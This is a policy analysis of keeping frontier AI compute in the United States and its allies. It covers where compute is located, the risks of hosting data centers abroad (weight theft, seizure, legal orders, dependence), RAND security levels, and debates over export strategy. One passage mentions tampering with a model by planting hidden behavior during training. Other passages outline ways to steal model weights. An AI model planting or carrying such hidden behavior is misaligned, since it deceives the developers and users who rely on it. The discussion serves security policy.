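# Keeping frontier AI in the United States and its closest allies, and the barriers to American firms building abroad

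## What frontier AI capability consists of and where it is located

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and what is needed to make them. The companies that build these systems are mostly American, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and most of the computers they use are in the United States. Successive American governments have tried to keep the strongest systems and the largest computing sites at home or in a few allied countries. American companies also have reasons to build abroad, including electricity, money, customers and foreign governments that want AI infrastructure in their own countries. How much the United States gives up when a company builds abroad depends on what the facility contains, who runs it and which governments have power over it.

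### The ingredients

To make a frontier model, a developer needs specialized chips, data centers to house them, electricity, researchers and a lot of capital. The product is a file of learned numbers called the model's weights. Some of these things, such as chips and weights, are small enough to carry across a border, but a data center has to stay where it is built.

AI chips are processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, and their combined computing power is called compute. A single chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and an ordinary cargo plane can carry thousands. A government can stop chips at a border or seize them from a warehouse. Chips are also hard to copy. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and the Washington think tank CNAS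 (2026) describes chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of compute this year. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) regard compute as the ingredient most open to deliberate policy because it is physical, officials can track it, and it passes through very few suppliers.

A data center cannot move, and the government of the country where it stands (the host country) can inspect, tax or close it. But computing equipment accounts for about 80 percent of the capital cost, according to a Bank of America estimate cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and owners replace that equipment every three to six years. An investor could therefore in principle remove most of what it put into a foreign site, if the host country allowed it. The electricity supply is tied to the site, and the largest planned sites will need several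 gigawatts, each equal to the output of a typical nuclear power plant.

Model weights, at the other extreme, fit on a handful of storage drives and cost almost nothing to copy. Anyone who copies them has the model, provided they also have chips to run it on, and the original owner may not notice. The copy soon falls behind, though, because developers update their models often. Researchers can emigrate and take their knowledge with them, and no government can confiscate that knowledge as it can a shipment of chips. Capital moves freely until someone spends it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put 2026 spending on computing clusters by the biggest American technology companies at some $670 billion, about 2 percent of American GDP.

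### Training and inference

Compute has two main uses, training and inference. In training, developers feed a model enormous amounts of data and adjust its weights step by step until it performs well. Inference is running the trained model to answer a customer's question, write a program or carry out research.

A large training run uses tens of thousands of chips or more for weeks or months. The chips constantly exchange results and need very fast links to one another, which favors one big site or a few sites close together. These sites hardly need to be near customers. A company can train a model in Texas and sell it in Tokyo, so it can choose the training site for power, speed of construction, cost and security.

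During inference, a user is often waiting while each request travels to the data center and back, and the resulting delay is called latency. Cruzes (2026), in *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure*, reviews research on moving cloud work to places with cleaner electricity. Jobs that tolerate delay can move, but limits on latency and spare capacity, along with regulation, keep much of the rest in place. Laws that require certain data to stay within a country's borders are another reason to run inference locally, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect many customers to demand local compute.

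Only some inference benefits from being near users. A delay of a tenth of a second matters in a spoken conversation but hardly at all when an AI agent spends hours on a programming task. Developers also run a great deal of inference for themselves, to conduct experiments and generate training data for newer models, and the location of customers doesn't matter for that work.

A frontier facility is a data center large and advanced enough to train or develop frontier AI, rather than only serve users. The boundary is blurry because both kinds of facility use much the same chips and differ mainly in scale and in the network between the chips. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins used a similar division in a 2024 census of the AI chips that public cloud companies rent out. As Cruzes summarizes it, a small "Compute North" has enough advanced chips to develop AI, a "Compute South" has chips suited mainly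 to running it, and the remaining countries form a "Compute Desert."

### Where the compute stands

The most quoted figures for each country's share of AI computing power come from Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI. In its count of clusters, which are large groups of linked AI chips, the United States held about three quarters of global cluster performance in May 2025 and China held 15 percent. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put China's share at 14 percent in 2025 and the European Union's at less than 5 percent. They write that all the major publicly reported AI data centers in Europe together appear to have less computing power than the single Amazon and Anthropic cluster at New Carlisle, Indiana.

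Epoch AI's researchers compile this count by listing individual clusters from public reports and estimating each one's performance from the number and type of its chips or, if those are unknown, from the site's power capacity. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the paper behind the dataset, that it covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total in March 2025, but they consider the national distribution broadly representative. The count is weakest for China, because so little about its infrastructure is public, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

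In October 2026 Epoch AI published a newer estimate that combines customs records with data on domestic chip production. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of all AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The two estimates use very different methods but both put the American share between 72 and 75 percent, which is a good reason to believe it.

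Trade records also have gaps, and Malaysia's export figures miss most of the servers it ships to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Epoch AI also counts compute by owner. It estimates how many chips the main designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei) have sold, then assigns them to buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. To account for differences in power, it converts the chips into H100-equivalents by dividing the number of operations each can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI found that five American hyperscalers (very large cloud and internet companies), Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle,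 owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone held about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

The ownership figures for China leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimated those separately, using allegations about how chips leave legitimate supply chains for one estimate and evidence of their resale inside China for another, then checking whether the two overlap. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, about a third of China's total compute, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If Google's 5 million is a quarter of the world total, the median is about 3 percent of that total and the top of the range is 8 percent. Smuggling therefore adds substantially to China's compute but does little to reduce the American lead.

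A bigger problem with all these numbers is their age. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months. At that pace, most existing compute is newer than the May 2025 cluster count, and a few very large foreign projects could shift the shares within a couple of years.

National totals also don't show how compute is distributed among data centers or what it is used for. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. For a big training run, that gap may matter more than the national shares. Epoch AI also judges that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to users other than the top AI developers. Google and Meta, for instance, use many of their chips to choose advertisements and rank content, which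 has little to do with frontier AI. America's three-quarters share of the world's AI compute is therefore a poor measure of its share of frontier capability, which is probably higher.

### Which countries count as the closest allies

No official list of "closest allies" exists for AI. The narrowest common list is the Five Eyes intelligence partnership of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Most writers add Japan, South Korea and the larger or more technically advanced NATO members, such as Germany, France and the Netherlands. Taiwan often appears because of TSMC, although it has no defense treaty with the United States. The Commerce Department made its own list for the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into three tiers for access to chips.

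The choice of list matters in practice because the closest allies do not always have the most compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major publicly known concentration of working AI chips in Australia, Italy or South Korea. The United Arab Emirates, which they class as a Gulf autocracy, is on few lists of close allies but has one of the largest AI campuses under development anywhere.

### Location, ownership and legal reach

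Five American companies own the 71 percent of the world's AI compute given above, including what they keep in Europe and Asia. The 72 percent is the compute that has gone to the United States, whoever owns it. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, draw the same distinction between ownership and location for the whole AI supply chain, from raw materials to finished services. In their scheme, Swiss companies hold nine positions while Swiss territory hosts one, and Vietnamese companies hold one while Vietnamese territory hosts four. They caution that neither ownership nor location is enough by itself to establish government control.

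Ownership can mean several things, because one firm may own the land and building, another the chips, and a third may run the site for a tenant that trains models there. Epoch AI's entry for the OpenAI campus at Abilene, Texas, describes a plan in which Oracle leases the cluster, Microsoft leases it from Oracle and OpenAI rents it from Microsoft. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little of the compute they used as of early 2026, so a count by owner attributes their compute to cloud companies. The companies at Abilene all answer to the same government, but at the planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 is the builder and is to operate the site with several American companies.

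Governments have two main grounds for claiming authority over a data center. Under the territorial principle of international law, a state has jurisdiction over what happens on its soil. Under the nationality principle, it also has jurisdiction over its own citizens and companies when they act abroad. An American cloud company with a data center in France is therefore subject to both French and American law, which can conflict.

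*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure how far nationality extends a government's reach. The researchers looked for data center projects in 193 countries, using the AI search engine Perplexity to find candidates and then checking the public sources by hand. The search, which ended in the third quarter of 2024, found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, with about $360 billion of recorded investment. Where they could, the researchers noted the nationality of each project's operator, defined as the company that runs the data center or provides cloud services from it, not one that supplies only money or hardware. Few projects disclose how many chips they have, so the researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity.

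| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese (including within China) | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0–1% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects, but those projects account for nearly half of the investment. American companies were the only identified operators, by investment, in 26 countries, compared with eight for Chinese companies. Chinese operators outside China accounted for about 1 percent of the investment, mostly in Africa and South Asia. Counting suppliers, owners and financiers as well as operators, American companies had some role in projects worth 93 percent of the AI investment. Every AI project that disclosed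 its processors used American designs.

The large "none identified" row is the study's main weakness. Some of those projects were still plans with no named operator. The American share is about 75 percent of the investment with a known operator, so 48 percent may well be too low. But the researchers found little public information about data centers in China, where American operators are rare, and better coverage there would lower the American share. The sample also predates the largest projects of 2025 and 2026. About one project in eight had reported a serious setback, such as a delay or cancellation, so not all of the planned investment will become working compute.

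Richardson and colleagues then combined their result with an estimate by the market researcher Synergy that 54 percent of the world's data center capacity stands in the United States. All of that falls under American territorial jurisdiction. Of the remaining 46 percent, they assumed that American companies operate 48 percent, as in their sample:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

So American law might have some claim on 76 percent of world compute, or 80 percent if the 56 percent share for AI projects abroad replaces the 48 percent. The authors call this a rough initial estimate. The 54 percent is a doubtful starting point because Synergy counts the capacity of hyperscale data centers in general, and AI chips are more concentrated in the United States than ordinary servers are. Starting from Epoch AI's 72 percent and using the 56 percent share abroad gives about 88 percent. That figure mixes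 data from different years, so it is only precise enough to support saying "most."

A legal claim is also much weaker than control. The host country has a claim on the same building, and countries whose citizens' data is stored there may have one too. Richardson and colleagues point out that which claim prevails depends on enforcement power, existing agreements between the governments and whether the company cooperates. The host's police can reach the chips within the hour, while the US government has to work through the company.

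## What a facility on foreign soil exposes: theft, seizure, legal compulsion and dependence

A host government can exploit a data center by sending in the police, helping someone copy the models, issuing orders that the company has to obey, or waiting until the company depends on the site and then asking for favors. Some of the resulting damage is permanent, but a company could recover from the rest within months.

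### Aschenbrenner's case against the Gulf

The best-known version of the security argument is in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the intellectual work of human experts, could arrive as early as 2027. He expected it to automate AI research and soon produce systems far beyond human ability. If so, AGI might run on the clusters that companies were planning in 2024. He compared having chip factories abroad to having uranium deposits abroad, and having the AGI data center abroad to building and storing the nuclear weapons themselves there.

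Some companies were looking to the Middle East for money and sites, and Aschenbrenner saw three dangers in that. A Gulf government could use its physical access to steal the model weights and perhaps pass them to China. It could seize the data centers once the race to AGI intensified. Even if it did neither, the threat that it might could give it influence over American decisions. He recalled how much the United States had regretted its dependence on Middle Eastern energy in the 1970s. He did not object to sites in close democratic allies.

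In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast the same month, Leopold Aschenbrenner supposed that Gulf states held 25 percent of the compute and seized it, leaving the world's other AI builders with only three times as much. The interviewer asked why the ratio mattered if the Gulf states fell short of the 100 million AI researchers that a full compute fleet might run. Aschenbrenner answered that 33 million could still do a great deal, possibly including designing new biological weapons.

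A December 2024 article from the Carnegie Endowment restated the case and added historical parallels: the nationalization of British and American oil interests in Iran and Saudi Arabia, Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal in 1956, and the Saudi agents who took sensitive information from Twitter in 2014 and 2015. These examples cover both seizure and theft, and they don't all fit data centers equally well.

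### Theft of weights and research secrets

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 security and AI experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* and listed 38 ways to steal a model. Many work from anywhere in the world, such as exploiting a software flaw or tricking an employee out of a password. Others need someone nearby to bribe or blackmail staff, get hired under false pretenses, plug a device into a machine, or read information from the signals that computing equipment gives off. The list also includes armed break-ins and military takeover.

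A host government has an advantage in every local method of theft. It can pressure employees who live in the country, has authority over the building's contractors and utilities, and can decline to investigate another country's spies. RAND mostly assumed a foreign state working in secret when it rated how feasible each method is. It warns that companies will find weights significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for such operations on their own soil.

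Nobody can undo a theft of weights, although the stolen copy soon falls behind newer models. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), the thief could remove the model's safeguards and redistribute it. Aschenbrenner's worst case is a theft just as models become able to do AI research by themselves, because the thief could then use the stolen model to build its successors. A country hosting a large American cluster would also have the chips to do this.

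Someone with the same access could tamper with a model instead of stealing it, for example by planting hidden behavior during training. The developer would keep using and selling the damaged model until it discovered the tampering. It could then go back to an earlier version or retrain, which makes tampering easier to repair than theft.

Research secrets are harder to protect than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Such a method can leak through a conversation, a conference talk or a glimpse of a screen. Experts consulted for the paper rated leaks through people as highly feasible for every kind of attacker, from amateurs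 to the strongest states.

How many of these secrets a foreign site exposes depends largely on who works there. If the developer's researchers stay in California and run the cluster remotely, local technicians will overhear little. But the training code still has to run on the foreign machines, and stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

The Twitter case is a good parallel for insider theft but weak evidence that location matters, because the Saudi agents were Twitter employees in California. The Google engineer whom American prosecutors charged in 2024 with stealing AI code also worked in California. According to the indictment, he pasted the code into Apple's Notes app on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. The Carnegie Endowment article reasonably argues that such operations would be easier for a government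 on its own soil, but they were not very hard in the United States.

### RAND's security levels and American sites

RAND's 2024 study also proposed five security levels, which have become the usual terms for discussing this subject. Each level describes the strongest attacker a system can probably stop and includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Example of a protection |
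|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights only on servers, in guarded buildings |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No connection to outside networks |

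The SL4 limit on outgoing data works because frontier weights are so large. Two terabytes would take about six months to send over a one-megabit-per-second link, while written answers need very little capacity. Such a limit can stop a remote hacker, but not someone who physically removes the drives.

The SL5 entry in the table comes from a later document, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published this first draft of detailed requirements in March on behalf of a nonprofit task force that includes security staff from frontier AI companies. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Their main use case is a company close to fully automating its AI research. They want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

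Parts of the draft would make foreign sites harder to use. It requires each "weight enclave," the isolated zone where systems can touch the weights directly, to fit inside one facility, and large transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted physical drives. Thiergart and colleagues say this might make it infeasible to spread a training run over distant sites. A company working at this level probably couldn't use a data center overseas as a simple extension of one in Texas. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. For a site abroad, that help would also require the host country's cooperation.

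American sites do not appear to be close to this standard. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), no company met even SL3 at the time. That assessment is more than a year old, and companies may have improved since, but the requirements for SL5 are still a draft. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND study, calls for a national program to reach that level.

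Domestic sites also contain foreign hardware. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that components from existing supply chains could give China hidden access to the most sensitive American data centers, and that bringing those supply chains to the United States would take years.

In the "Lock Down the Labs" chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wrote that American companies were practically handing their secrets to China. He quoted a security expert's estimate that even after an all-out private effort to protect the weights, China could probably still steal them if it made the theft its top priority. This weakens his case for building on American soil, at least as protection against Chinese theft. If Chinese hackers can already copy a model from a server in Iowa, moving the server to Abu Dhabi helps China less than it seems to. It helps the host government more,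 because that government may not have hackers as skilled and would gain easier access to the server.

So location matters more as security improves. Few thieves need to enter a weakly protected site, because it is so easy to attack remotely. Once remote attacks are closed off, the remaining ways in are through the building, its staff and its suppliers, where a host government is strongest.

### Seizure

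A government needs only soldiers or police to seize a data center, if it is willing to bear the consequences. It gets the chips immediately, along with any weights the owner fails to delete or lock in time. The owner can buy new computing capacity but cannot get the weights back.

Egypt's takeover of the Suez Canal company is the precedent that should worry investors most. Most of the company's foreign pilots walked out afterward, but Egyptian crews kept the ships moving. A host government could likewise seize a data center and keep it running if local engineers already operated it. The data center would lose its value much sooner, though, because AI chips last only a few years, while a canal stays useful for a century with some dredging.

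Iran, by contrast, earned almost nothing from oil for about three years after it nationalized its British-run oil industry in 1951, because foreign technicians left and a boycott closed its export markets. A country that seized American chips could likewise expect no spare parts, software updates or new chips from American suppliers. According to the 2024 Carnegie Endowment article, China couldn't make enough advanced chips at the time to replace those supplies, though this might change. But the host would have one advantage over Iran, because a government can use compute at home, while Iran had to sell its oil abroad to benefit from it.

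The Saudi case is a better example of a host country slowly improving its bargaining position than of seizure. Saudi Arabia bought Aramco from its American owners in stages between 1973 and 1980, not in the 1950s as the Carnegie Endowment article says, and American companies kept working with it.

Seizure is a poor way to become a lasting AI power, because a seized fleet would quickly lose its importance if the host could get no new chips. Suppose, using Aschenbrenner's figures, that a host takes 25 percent of the world's compute, while the other 75 percent doubles every nine months, in line with Epoch AI's growth estimate for newly sold chips. The rest of the world would go from three times the host's compute to six times after nine months, 12 times after 18 months and 48 times after three years.

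Seizing a facility would be more tempting to a host government that wanted compute for only a few months. Aschenbrenner thought automated researchers might do a decade's work in a year. If he is right, a host could do something important with the chips long before they were obsolete. If AI advances more gradually, the host would be giving up its future supply of chips, and probably much of its other foreign investment, for a few years' use of aging hardware.

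### Orders under local law

A host country's courts, regulators and intelligence agencies can order a company to hand over data or change how it operates, and a company with staff and property in the country usually has to comply. The order may be secret. If a local firm runs the building, the government can serve the order on that firm, and the American tenant may not hear of it.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) treats legal compulsion as a risk even in friendly countries, because close allies have their own legal and intelligence systems, which do not always serve American interests. The paper, a scoping paper for a planned series, gives no example of such an order against an AI data center.

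In the nearest well-known case, the British government secretly ordered Apple in early 2025 to provide access to its users' encrypted cloud backups, according to press reports. Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest backup encryption in Britain. The case supports Brookings' point about allies, but Britain could issue the order because Apple does business there, regardless of where it keeps its servers. A company that sells AI services in a country is exposed to many such orders even if it builds nothing there.

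A local data center makes it harder for a company to refuse a government's orders, because the government can threaten the building and the people who work in it. The most likely losses are customers' data and perhaps control over what the AI will answer. An order to hand over the model's weights would be far more serious. The company can reverse a change to its operations when the order lapses, or leave the country, but it can't take back data it has disclosed.

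### Dependence

Dependence builds up without anyone breaking a rule. As a company puts a larger share of its compute in one country, that government's requests about taxes, chip exports or foreign policy get faster attention. Brookings compares this to American reliance on Taiwan for chips. It says the United States might also have to make new commitments to defend training clusters if they became concentrated abroad.

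Economists call the usual pattern in mines and oil fields the obsolescing bargain. Before an investor builds, the host country has to offer good terms. Afterward, the investor can't leave and the host can demand more. Data centers follow this pattern only in part, because most of the capital is in equipment that soon needs replacing. The host needs the American supplier again every few years, so the investor regains some bargaining power with each generation of chips.

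The oil shocks of the 1970s are an imperfect guide to this risk. An oil exporter could stop selling to the United States and still have its oil, whereas a host country that cuts off an American company's access to its facility is left with machines it can't replace or update. The cutoff would still hurt the company, because research and customer services would stop that day.

A host country's leverage over a company depends largely on how much of the company's compute it hosts. If a company's compute doubles every nine months, it will take about three weeks to recover from losing 5 percent of it and nearly four months to recover from losing a quarter. Both estimates assume that the company has powered buildings ready for the new chips, which is often the hard part. A company can limit its dependence by keeping any one country's share small and having spare sites elsewhere, but it has to do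 this before a dispute begins.

Brookings also lists physical attack as a risk, after Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East in March 2026. An agreement with a friendly host government doesn't remove this risk, because the government may be unable to prevent such an attack.

### Encryption, operators and allies

Supporters of building abroad can accept these risks and still argue that companies can manage them. Much depends on how well encryption protects the weights from someone who has the machine. Stored weights are safe if the keys are elsewhere, but a chip has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them. Many modern chips do this inside a protected area called a trusted execution environment, which keeps out other software on the same machine, including software that the data center's administrators control.

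This protects well against hackers and dishonest administrators, but much less well against a state that can take chips to a laboratory. Thiergart and colleagues note that the makers of commercial AI chips don't design against physical attacks, and that the protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on the separate general-purpose processor beside them. They want tamper protection built into the AI chips themselves, but expect new hardware security features to take years to develop.

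Unlike encryption, an American operator can choose and watch the staff, keep the keys in the United States, and delete weights when trouble starts. ChinaTalk's *About That AI Middle East Deal* includes a similar argument that the United States might place many data centers in the Gulf without really handing over the compute or trusting the hosts, provided the hosts accepted whatever terms that required. That is a large condition, and an American operator would still be subject to local law and unable to hold off an army.

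The reply is stronger for close allies. A site at SL4 in Britain or Japan would be better protected against Chinese spies than an American site at SL2, and most of these writers fear Chinese theft more than any other loss. The Carnegie Endowment article reports that the Gulf states' programs for sharing intelligence and catching insiders lag far behind those of America's Western allies. It is hard to imagine the British or Japanese government seizing an American data center unless the alliance collapsed. Legal orders and some dependence remain risks, but both do less lasting harm than the theft of a frontier model. The comparison is hypothetical, though, because outsiders can't check the security level of individual sites, and a site in an allied country may still be poorly guarded.

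### Which work could go where

Brookings concludes that none of these risks necessarily rules out foreign hosting. It wants policymakers to ask "which assets and workloads can be located in which jurisdictions and under what conditions." It says the answer should take into account what kind of work the site does, whether an American or a foreign company runs it, and how closely the host's aims match those of the United States. Brookings has not yet estimated how likely any of the risks are. The project receives funding from Google.org, the philanthropic arm of Google, which builds data centers around the world.

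Suppose an American developer is offered a large site abroad. It could use the site to train its next model, to run its newest model for internal research, or to answer customers' questions with a model it has already released.

| Work | What is on the site | What a thief gets | What a shutdown does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | Unfinished weights, training data and code | The next model before its release, and some of the methods behind it | Stops the run until another big cluster is free |
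| Internal research inference | The newest weights, experiments and results | A working AI researcher and its latest findings | Slows research; other sites can take some of the work |
| Customer inference | A released model's weights, customers' data | A model that will soon age, and private data | Gives customers slower service from farther away |

Training is the hardest job to justify doing abroad, because the site holds nearly everything a rival would want and customers gain nothing from having it nearby. The developer can save copies of the unfinished model elsewhere, so that a shutdown would delay the training run rather than destroy it, but it must then protect each copy as well.

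When a company uses AI models for its internal research, the work is technically inference, but Brookings counts it as frontier development, along with training. It uses the strongest model available, often before the public has it, and produces the company's next ideas. As AI does more of the research, this may become the most valuable work to steal, because a thief would get both the model and the records of its research.

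Customer inference is the strongest candidate for moving abroad, because some users benefit from a nearby site and the company can usually reroute their requests in an emergency. It is also the work most exposed to local orders for personal data. Theft of the model's weights could still be a serious loss, because a company's best released model may be close to its best model of any kind. Aschenbrenner wanted inference clusters to have the same intense security as training clusters. The developer could limit the loss from theft by serving only older or smaller models from riskier countries, and theft isn't a concern for models whose weights are already public.

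A rule that treats inference and training differently would be hard to enforce. Aschenbrenner pointed out that the two kinds of compute are hard to tell apart, since some training is largely running the model and grading its answers, and a company can later link separate clusters. The same chips could serve customers during the day and run research at night. A license that allowed only inference abroad would therefore need to specify which models may run there and for whom, and someone would have to be able to check that the operator complied.

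## Lead time, leverage and the case for spreading American AI

Many supporters of keeping frontier AI at home care more about the balance of power between countries than about the security of individual sites. They think a government that holds most of the world's compute can stay ahead of its rivals, bargain with everyone else and limit how many countries can build the most dangerous systems. Critics think the United States would gain more by selling AI to as much of the world as possible while its products are still the best.

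### The argument from power

The argument runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI will bring large military and economic advantages to the countries that have the best systems and the most capacity to run them.
2. Developing it and using it widely take a great deal of compute, which is scarce.
3. The United States and its allies can decide who gets that compute.
4. If they hold on to it, they can therefore keep a lead, gain bargaining power and keep the number of competitors small.

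*Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025), written for CNAS, defends the premises about compute in detail. A developer with more compute can train larger models, run more experiments, produce better training data and use more computation for each answer. The improved models then help to design the next ones, so a lead in compute should compound. Governments can control the supply of compute through Nvidia and ASML as well as TSMC. Nvidia has about 90 percent of the market for data center AI processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

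Egan accepts that holding compute can't stop other countries from eventually reaching today's capabilities, because better methods keep reducing the amount needed. It can only help the holder reach the next capabilities first, which is why supporters talk about lead time more than monopoly. The value of a lead depends on what the holder can do with it. A year's head start on a system that can break into other countries' networks could be worth far more than the extra sales from a year's head start on a better office assistant.

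More competitors could make AI development less safe, according to the December 2024 Carnegie Endowment article. The race between the United States and China already gives both sides reasons to cut corners on testing. If Washington exports large clusters and advanced model weights, a third or fourth country could join, leaving everyone with even less room for caution. While American companies are well ahead, they or their regulators could in theory use some of that lead for safety work.

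But a lead only allows developers to be cautious, without ensuring that they will be. American developers also race one another, so having few countries at the frontier does not mean having few competitors. An American data center abroad doesn't automatically create a new competitor either, because the host would still need either a stolen model or its own researchers and control of the chips. The argument is therefore stronger against selling chips to foreign developers than against American companies running sites abroad.

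### Control, diffusion and leverage

The Carnegie Endowment article draws on dozens of interviews with companies, officials and academics, some of them in Abu Dhabi, Bangalore and Riyadh. It sorts their views on AI exports into three strategies. It calls these groupings crude, since some people, for instance, want controls on chips but not on software.

| Strategy | Policy | Main supporters in 2024 |
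|---|---|---|
| Control | Keep the best chips, large clusters and frontier weights within a small club of allies | National security officials; analysts who expect rapid progress |
| Diffusion | Sell American AI widely and quickly, with few controls, especially on software | Technology companies and investors; analysts who expect gradual progress |
| Leverage | Trade access to AI for commitments, country by country | Promoters of international safety standards; foreign policy specialists seeking influence |

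The club would include the Five Eyes countries and probably Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. India, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the UAE would be outside it.

Much of the disagreement between supporters of control and supporters of diffusion comes from different forecasts. Supporters of control often expect sudden breakthroughs within a few years. If they are right, even a short delay for rivals could be decisive and would justify losing some exports. Supporters of diffusion more often compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change economies and armies. The article cites the scholars Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who found that such general-purpose technologies have affected the balance of power slowly and indirectly. On that view, using AI across many industries will help a country more than having the best model first.

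Forecasts of AI's pace also affect how much a rival supplier matters. If the next three years are decisive, a Chinese chip industry that matures in ten will come too late. But if AI takes thirty years to transform economies, today's controls will probably stop working long before then.

Supporters of diffusion also want to sell early because customers who build their software around one cloud find it expensive to switch. Industry sources in the Carnegie Endowment article gave this as one reason for Microsoft's partnership with the Emirati company G42. Some supporters add that AI systems carry the values of the country that built them. Not all supporters oppose export controls. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* (2025) argues that controls have given the United States more time, which it should use to sell chips, cloud services, models and applications abroad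 as a package.

The United States can use its leverage to make narrow or broad demands. Lennart Heim, then at RAND, and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI wanted buyers to accept safety and security conditions, which might include reporting AI incidents, protecting model weights and checking who rents their chips. Others would ask for more, such as fewer dealings with Huawei, access to military bases or peace between Israel and Saudi Arabia. American negotiators have to guess how much the other side values access to American technology. They give away a strategic technology if they ask for too little, and may lose the customer to another supplier if they ask for too much. Bargaining is also slow. Microsoft complained about the wait for licenses for its G42 project, even after G42 had reportedly removed its Huawei equipment.

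Control and leverage both fail if customers can get something similar from another supplier. The case for selling quickly assumes that such a supplier will appear.

### The CNAS compromise

Egan's 2025 report combines parts of all three strategies. Frontier training would stay in the United States and its closest allies, and the United States would control the world's largest clusters. American companies would supply "subfrontier" compute to other countries, while export controls would keep China from using American and allied compute for strategic gain.

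Egan wants American firms to supply computing infrastructure to the rest of the world because it is hard to replace. A country can switch from one AI model to another fairly easily, but it will not readily abandon a data center and its power supply. Huawei's success with 5G mobile networks is a warning, because its equipment was already in many countries, including Britain, when technical analysis showed that operators cannot secure a 5G network against the company that supplies it. The British operator BT estimated that removing the equipment would cost it about $646 million, and Huawei still has about 30 percent of the world market for telecommunications equipment.

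The compromise fits the distinction between frontier training and customer inference, but the line between frontier and subfrontier moves every year. According to Epoch AI data in Egan's report, the compute used to train notable models has doubled about every six months since 2010. At that rate, a cluster just large enough for a frontier training run today will have a quarter of the necessary capacity in a year. This makes exports safer, because an exported cluster soon falls behind unless its owner keeps adding chips. Officials would also have to keep revising any fixed limit.

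The line is hard to apply to Egan's own list of partners. Australia and Britain would become partners in frontier AI, and Brazil and India would get tailored agreements. The UAE and Saudi Arabia would get large, secure data centers, with safeguards to keep them from overtaking the United States in compute. The five-gigawatt campus planned in Abu Dhabi is frontier-scale, so the compromise there depends on who runs the site and what they may do with it.

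### How much compute China can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei will make 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, which gives Huawei less than 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing power, or 6 percent at the top of Epoch AI's range.

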